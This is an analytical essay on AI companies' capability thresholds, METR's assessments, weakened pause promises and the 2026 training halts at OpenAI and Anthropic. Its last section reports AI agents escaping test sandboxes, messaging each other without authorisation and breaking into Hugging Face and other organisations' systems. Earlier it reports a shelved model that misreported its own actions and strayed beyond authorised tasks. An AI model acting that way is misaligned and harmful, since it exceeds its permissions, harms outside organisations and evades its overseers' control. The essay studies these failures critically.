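If the harm prevented is 100 times the cost of responding, the company should act whenever p, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, is above 1%. If the harm is only five times the cost, the company can wait until p reaches 20%. A company can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before a long halt than before switching on a filter. But an expensive response also gives the company an incentive to conclude that it has ruled the danger out.

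### Safeguards without proof of danger

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons but, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. On 17 July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

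Both companies showed some humility about their tests by accepting extra costs, and the risk of annoying legitimate users, to guard against a danger they had not confirmed.

The decisions are weaker evidence about whether the companies overestimated their control. Both released their products, so they were relying on safeguards instead of on the model's lack of ability, and a company that doubts its tests can still trust its filters too much. Filtering dangerous biology questions also leaves most of the business untouched. Acting on the same doubt would take more humility if it meant stopping training.

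OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026, with more to lose. Its framework calls for safeguards before release at the "High" level, and also during development at the "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, "Critical" covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra might meet this threshold. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of the model's development after internal tests showed significant progress in cybersecurity and agentic coding.

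The newsletter reported in its headline that Astra had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI's own claim was qualified with "might". A precautionary decision shows that a company thought a crossing was possible, so it can't be counted as a crossing that the company's tests detected.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was harder to assess than biology, where test questions have right answers. Until early 2026, the threshold included the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By late 2025, Anthropic's models were scoring close to the maximum on its research tests, so it also asked its employees whether the models had crossed the threshold.

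For the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool. The median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity, and the mean estimate was more than triple. None of the 18 thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the company surveyed 16 people, and none thought that better tools could turn the model into such a replacement within three months.

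When none of 18 people says yes, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in six on the share of similar employees who would say yes. A larger survey would lower that limit, but it would only measure staff opinion more precisely. The staff could all be wrong, because they worked at the same company, used the same model and mostly saw the same kinds of task.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

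People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the error in the programmers' estimates is still a reason to distrust self-reported speedups. One reader commenting on *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dismissed Anthropic's productivity figures for this reason.

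If employees do exaggerate how much AI helps them, surveying them should make a company too quick to suspect that a threshold has been crossed. Answers to the question about replacing a researcher could be wrong in either direction. Employees may underrate a model if they spend all day correcting its mistakes, or overrate it if they have just watched it finish a week's work.

METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced any researchers. This objection soon became important.

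### A threshold based on speed

Anthropic's research threshold also has a test based on the pace of progress. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, but automation must plausibly account for much of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A doubled pace means two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each ordinarily triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, so a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain in a year.

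This is much harder to achieve than doubling researchers' output. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach 81, which is three years of improvement in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and then asks how much faster the researchers would have to work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. Her simple model gives researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments equal weight:

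research progress = √(labour × experimental computing)

If the computing power available for experiments stays the same, tripling research progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. In informal polls that October, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. These figures are compatible with a doubled pace of progress but don't establish it. An engineer who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

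METR tried to measure the pace more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. The index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable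 assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. A slow stretch before October 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was substantially uncertain about that judgement.

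Cotra read these findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's central estimate makes that reading reasonable, but its range extends well below two. One of the policy's two baselines is the company's fastest period before AI helped much, and METR may have used a slower period for its comparison.

### "Less than two"

METR also complained about what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report.

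The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could equally have taken "less than two" to mean 1.2, which would have left plenty of time to prepare. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It is right, because the company's policy is to act at two, and the private estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the risk report covered. Anthropic was at fault for reporting a close call as a clear one, but this doesn't show that it knew it had crossed the threshold and hid it.

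### What outsiders could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals and to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

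That reason has some merit, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. But the same information is commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and he agreed with many of its conclusions.

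The missing material concerns the questions that matter most for the threshold. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are missing, although the policy depends on that attribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress, which readers need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

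Public releases don't fully show how fast AI is improving. In August Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible.

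Even METR depended on records that Anthropic chose to provide, and it did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. METR's September check of Claude Mythos 5.1 had also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, though METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact that review but removed nothing.

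### A crossing declared in advance

Anthropic announced its decision in its filings to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph from them. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

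A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast makes sense here. Test scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it has finished, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had kept its forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's assessment.

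The announcement is better evidence of humility than the precautions of 2025, because it concerned a threshold with much larger consequences and came before there was proof that the threshold had been met. But Anthropic had other reasons to make it, since a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out a serious risk, and investors may see faster progress as good news. Anthropic had also read METR's findings before publication, because it had decided what to redact. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have reached the same decision without METR. At the time of the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

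### Have the errors run in one direction?

Most known errors about the pace of AI research are underestimates. Anthropic has admitted that it recognised an acceleration late, and its public wording in August made the pace look slower than its private analysis did. Mowshowitz also traces how estimates rose in the autumn of 2026, from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in another and then to METR's 1.9. This rise is weaker evidence of error, because "at least 1.5" doesn't contradict 1.9 and each new estimate drew on newer models.

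Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders made the same mistake. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Neither would have profited from a low estimate, though both had less inside information than Anthropic.

The precautions in biology may have been false alarms, since some of those models may never have been dangerous. A company that applies safeguards early will rarely find out that it didn't need them, whereas a missed crossing can come to light later, so the record probably contains too few false alarms. The record also comes mostly from one company, because no other developer's research threshold has had a comparable public investigation. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind listed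 its AI research thresholds as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, but that judgement could be wrong.

A developer that tends to notice late that it has crossed a threshold can compensate by setting an earlier warning level that is easier to measure. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that adding such earlier thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards, "may be sensible". Four months later, it declared that it had met the full threshold.

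## What happened to the promises to pause

In February 2026, in the third major version of its policy, Anthropic withdrew the promise that would most clearly have obliged it to stop if its safeguards fell behind. That November, it declared that it had met its research threshold.

### Anthropic's promise through its versions

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. It sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic gave detailed definitions of levels 2 and 3, which covered models it expected to manage. It left level 4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such models would need, even though they were the most likely to require a pause.

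In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to halt training, or to wait a long time between training a model and releasing it. This is fairly good evidence that somebody at the company took the possibility of a pause seriously, since money held for a halt can't be spent on computing power. Later versions dropped the promise. The company may have stopped expecting to pause, or it may have felt it could raise money so easily that it no longer needed to plan for a pause.

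Even the first version included an exception under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to cover ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its models would add little to the danger. The October version still required Anthropic to pause training if a new model matched one that needed level 3 security and the company did not yet have that security.

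Version 3.0 ended the unilateral promise. It separates the measures Anthropic will take "regardless of what others do" from those it recommends for the whole industry. Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the company would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in second place could therefore continue with inadequate safeguards, which the 2023 text did not allow. The plans for better safeguards moved to a separate roadmap, whose contents Anthropic describes as "public goals" and not "hard commitments".

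### The case for the change and the case against

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

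The company also gave political and technical reasons. It said that governments had moved slowly and begun to put growth and competitiveness first, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards in the old policy's higher levels. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

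The technical reason shows that the old policy might have required a very long pause, but not that pausing would have been wrong, since the promise was to stop whenever safeguards weren't ready. To justify dropping it, Anthropic also has to argue that stopping alone would do little good because developers with weaker protections would carry on. The case therefore depends mostly on how rivals would respond, which is much harder to establish than the state of computer security.

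Critics worried about losing a clear point at which to stop. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. NASA's experience with O-rings gives this worry some support, since managers accepted a little more erosion at each step. Painter also found the change understandable because methods for assessing risk had fallen so far behind the models.

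Defenders can point to what the old policy achieved. According to Anthropic, having to meet level 3 led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Anthropic also says it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but that this would have betrayed the policy's intent. It is better for a company to weaken a promise openly than to keep it only by redefining its terms.

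That defence doesn't fully address the complaint about timing. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the higher levels, which was more honest than breaking the promise afterwards. But the rewrite also removed the constraint shortly before it might have become a serious burden.

### How other developers qualify their promises

OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

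Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do society much less good if only one company adopted them. Whether Google DeepMind followed its own protocols could depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The framework set no test for deciding when rivals had done too little, and it did not commit the company to announcing such a decision.

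These clauses show that the companies did not assume they could control one another, which is evidence against simply calling them overconfident about rivals. But the clauses can also weaken the companies' collective control. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and releasing any one model creates a 5% risk of disaster that further releases barely increase. A developer that expects the other four to release will conclude that its own release adds almost no risk. If all five reason this way, they will all release and the risk will be about 5%, although it would have been close to zero if they had all held back.

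OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, because the company can't use a rival's behaviour as a reason to drop to the rival's level. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased, and a company that wanted to release a model would have a reason to conclude that the risk hadn't increased.

A promise can also be precise but easy to meet. In August 2025, xAI required the models it releases to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Anyone with the score can check whether a model meets this limit, which is an advantage over a word like "adequate", but a model that lies in 49% of the test's cases would meet it.

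### How companies kept earlier promises

The most systematic study of AI companies' voluntary promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). It covers eight commitments that companies began making in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

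Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A pause does much less good if someone steals the weights and keeps developing the model.

The scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero on it if it published nothing, while a company with a good public policy might earn points without following it. Scores and conduct could differ especially widely on security, because companies have good reasons to keep details secret. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as meeting them. None of the eight was a promise to pause. The study therefore shows that companies often fail to demonstrate that they keep voluntary promises, but it doesn't show how they would act if a promise required them to stop.

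### What companies stopped in 2026

Developers stopped more work in 2026 than their written promises required. The table lists the main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. In each case, the company made its own decision.

| What stopped | Written trigger | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: running frontier models in research clusters with code or internet tools | None cited; it followed a security incident | OpenAI restarted the work in stages | Work without those tools |
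| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Partly | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, August: Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Yes, the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Astra work that met the rules |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | None cited; it followed another incident | 11 days | Tests of the company's defences by AI agents |
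| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No capability threshold cited | Permanent | Development of later models |
| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | None cited | Until its filters against misuse improve | Sale of existing models |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | None cited | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August is the clearest case of a written trigger taking effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Under the framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

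OpenAI acted a little earlier than the framework's wording required. The rule applies when a model "reaches" the Critical threshold, but OpenAI could say only that it could not rule this out. The rule also called for safeguards, not a complete halt, so OpenAI stopped because it did not have the safeguards ready.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader slowdown. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models meant for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour. The company attributed the slowdown to July's security incident, Astra's possible crossing and rapid progress in its research, so the written trigger explains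 only part of it.

OpenAI reported that the new rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so other Astra work slowed more.

The company also created a pause trigger for individual runs. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on those who want to continue, the reverse of NASA's approach before the Challenger launch. The short deadline also leaves little time to argue for an exception, but the pause still depends on staff who may hesitate.

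#### The September halt and the shelved model

In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not say how it would determine this, and said it expected to "hit pause" again.

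The halt lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Trying to defeat the new defences gives better evidence than checking that they are in place. But OpenAI itself set the test, ran it and decided that the results were good enough.

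The cause was not clear to the public at first. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, and Condon's report connected the two. In October, OpenAI said the reason was the research model's internet access. When a company can stop for any reason, outsiders may not learn why until later, so they can't tell whether it applies the same standard each time.

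Days after announcing the halt, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's safety standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authorised tasks and of reporting its own actions. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to catch a decline, but a company that relied on this alone could release any number of unsafe models as long as none was worse than the one before.

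OpenAI gave up more by scrapping Astra 6.1 than in the two training pauses, because it had already built the model. Releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November limited the loss. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. One good decision doesn't show that future executives would make the same choice.

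#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision.

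Twenty days before Amodei published this explanation, Anthropic had declared that it met its research threshold. The declaration may have influenced the delay, but he presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. He did not suggest that starting in November would have broken the company's policy.

Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. This makes the delay harder to dismiss as a gesture, since those people could have kept improving the next model while its training was on hold. Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

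Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. They estimate that a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would achieve more, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over that research.

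Both descriptions can be right, because Amodei measures the delay against a commercial race and Lifland measures its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could also have benefits that neither measures. If staff use the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let thieves copy the model, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. But anyone who assumed the delay gave society six more weeks to prepare would overestimate the extra time by a factor of about 17.

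### Three explanations for the weaker promises

A company will keep a promise to pause if the reasons to stop outweigh the cost of delay. In simplified form:

B + K > D

B is the good that the leaders believe stopping would do, K is the harm they would suffer from breaking the promise, and D is the harm from the delay, all measured on the same scale. If B is 50, K is 30 and D is 60, the company will pause, because B + K is 80, which is more than D. It will not pause if the leaders later decide that stopping would do less good and B falls to 20, or if B stays at 50 but D rises to 100. If K had been only 5, the company would not have paused even at the start.

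These three changes correspond to different explanations of what happened to Anthropic's promise. B falls if the company realized it had overestimated its influence on others. D rises if its incentives changed. K was always small if the promise was never firm. A company can also misjudge its own later choices if it doesn't foresee, when it makes a promise, how high D will become.

#### Overestimated influence

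Anthropic's own account fits fairly well with the view that it expected others to follow its lead and overestimated its influence on them. Anthropic writes that it had hoped the world would see the dangers clearly by the time models reached the higher levels, so that it could coordinate with governments on safeguards it could not build alone. It concedes that safety had yet to gain much support in the American federal government.

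Anthropic was right about some things, since rivals did adopt similar frameworks and several American states passed laws. It seems to have been more successful at getting others to publish plans than at getting them to act together. But "hoped" is weaker than "expected", and Anthropic wrote this account in 2026, when it had a policy change to justify. A company would also find it more comfortable to blame slow governments than its own unwillingness to stop.

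If this explanation is right, we should also expect a company that has lost faith in its influence over others to stop when the benefit doesn't depend on them. The stops of 2026 fit this. They all concerned the companies' own systems, such as insecure research computers, a deceptive model or weak filters. A developer can make its own computers safer by stopping work on them, whatever its rivals do.

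#### Changed incentives

If changed incentives explain the weaker promises, companies should become less willing to pause as the cost of delay rises, and it has risen. In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, and some of its investors were disappointed that it was behind Anthropic. OpenAI still paused part of its training that August, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a company from stopping.

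But incentives can also favour stopping. After a serious incident, a second one could bring lawsuits and new laws, and Condon notes that lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's July and September halts fit this pattern, but Anthropic's delay does not, at least if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. Stopping may therefore not have hurt the company much with investors, though one day's share price can't show why they were pleased.

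Some readers quoted by 刘 suspected that a pause for safety could become a standard way to explain a disappointing training run, and asked what evidence would let outsiders distinguish a real safety pause from an excuse. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has used a pause this way, but the suspicion is a reason to give less weight to a pause whose cause and results outsiders can't check.

#### A promise that was never firm

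Anthropic's promise was probably firm about safeguards the company knew how to build and much less firm about stopping for a long time. The policy contained ways to avoid a pause from the start: an emergency exception, undefined higher levels and the company's power to rewrite the policy. Karnofsky has also said that a substantial pause was not a core goal. But if the promise had never been firm, we would expect Anthropic to have done little to prepare for a halt, and it made a financial promise in 2023 and worked to meet level 3.

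#### Control over later choices

There is least evidence on whether Anthropic overestimated its control over its own later choices. The company changed its promise before keeping it would have required a long halt, so nobody saw it face that decision. All three explanations predict such a change, because leaders would want to rewrite the policy before it applied whether they had lost faith in their influence, faced rising costs or never meant to stop.

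Companies showed in 2026 that they can stop for a few weeks. OpenAI's two timed training halts add up to 25 days, and Anthropic planned a delay of at least six weeks. A pause under the 2023 promise could have lasted until Anthropic had safeguards that RAND considered impossible at the time. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic's delay was also easier than the one it had promised because the run had not begun. The company faced no escalation of commitment and had no nearly finished model to give up. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was harder because the model was finished, but the company could move on to a successor within weeks. No developer is publicly known to have given up a finished frontier model without another one on the way.

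## What containment incidents showed

OpenAI's halts in July and September 2026 both followed containment failures. In the more serious case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble almost eight weeks before they understood them.

### The isolation OpenAI assumed

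OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. To see their full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests and relied on a sandbox, a test environment meant to be separate from the internet and the company's own systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a "highly isolated environment".

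OpenAI used that phrase after the incident, when it had a reputation to protect. Its earlier conduct is better evidence of what it believed. An employee told Booth that staff did not monitor evaluations by default, although they watched the company's internal coding agents carefully. A company that expected its models to get out would have watched them more closely. Perhaps nobody had thought much about the risk. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the controls as a balance between security and usefulness, "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time".

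### Eight weeks of warnings

In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers did not understand the wider significance of this traffic until an audit in July.

A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced the activity to a test and decided it did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, responders found a serious breach of an internal system. They took the system offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents were again reaching the internet and sending each other unauthorised messages.

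The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The people who asked evidently did not suspect their own agents. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, after another internal alarm.

The alarm of 27 June was harder to interpret at the time than it seems now. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the staff on call had an innocent explanation for it. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alarms they had handled that month and how many had been harmless. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

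The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because responders had by then confirmed a serious breach. It suggests that OpenAI thought the repair had restored its control, when the repair had fixed one weakness and left others. But the people leading incident response did not yet know how much the agents' messages mattered. The company as a whole had better information than the people who made the decision, so the restart may reflect poor communication as much as overconfidence.

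In a smaller, later example, staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but the employee who spoke to Booth said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that staff always tried to patch the holes. If that is right, OpenAI had come to treat escapes as routine problems to repair, much as NASA treated eroded O-rings. One anonymous employee's account is weak evidence, but the day before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, it disclosed that it had shut down another internal system that had escaped its sandbox.

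### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In August they found a fourth, from January.

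Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had known that the test machines could reach the internet. The instructions to the model stated that it had no internet access, so there is a written record from before anything went wrong of what the testers believed, which can be compared with the fact that the connection was open. Few cases outside a laboratory show so clearly that people had less control than they thought.

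The error took about a day to find once somebody looked. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that a model in internal use had gained unauthorised access, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed him. Despite this warning, the company did not search its test records until a competitor's accident made the danger hard to ignore.

Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. It expressed "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and controls, and more alignment work, could overcome this type of risk. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made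 such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

The first explanation was more comfortable for Anthropic, since closing a connection is easier than changing how a model behaves. Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting that explanation.

### What "1 in 35,000" means

Four incidents in about 141,000 transcripts is a rate of roughly 1 in 35,000. But the fourth incident came from transcripts that the first search had missed, so the two counts don't quite cover the same transcripts. Other ways of counting give very different rates.

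| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The first three incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| All four incidents | About 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 35,000 |
| The six runs behind the first three incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| All four incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The last row comes from a wider search that Anthropic ran after finding the fourth incident. The search covered many kinds of work besides hacking tests and found no other case as severe.

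None of these rates is an estimate of risk. An incident needs an opening, such as a connection left on by mistake, and a model that takes it:

P(incident) = P(opening) × P(harmful act, given an opening)

Suppose two companies each find that their model misuses an opening in 1 of every 35,000 runs. At the first, 1 run in 100 has an opening, and the model misuses 1 opening in 350. At the second, only 1 run in 28,000 has an opening, but the model misuses four out of five. The overall rate doesn't show that the first company should worry most about its network and the second about its model.

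Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the second factor can be large. In a simulation of its most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real behaviour. Still, anyone who concluded from "1 in 35,000" that the model almost never misbehaves would be wrong.

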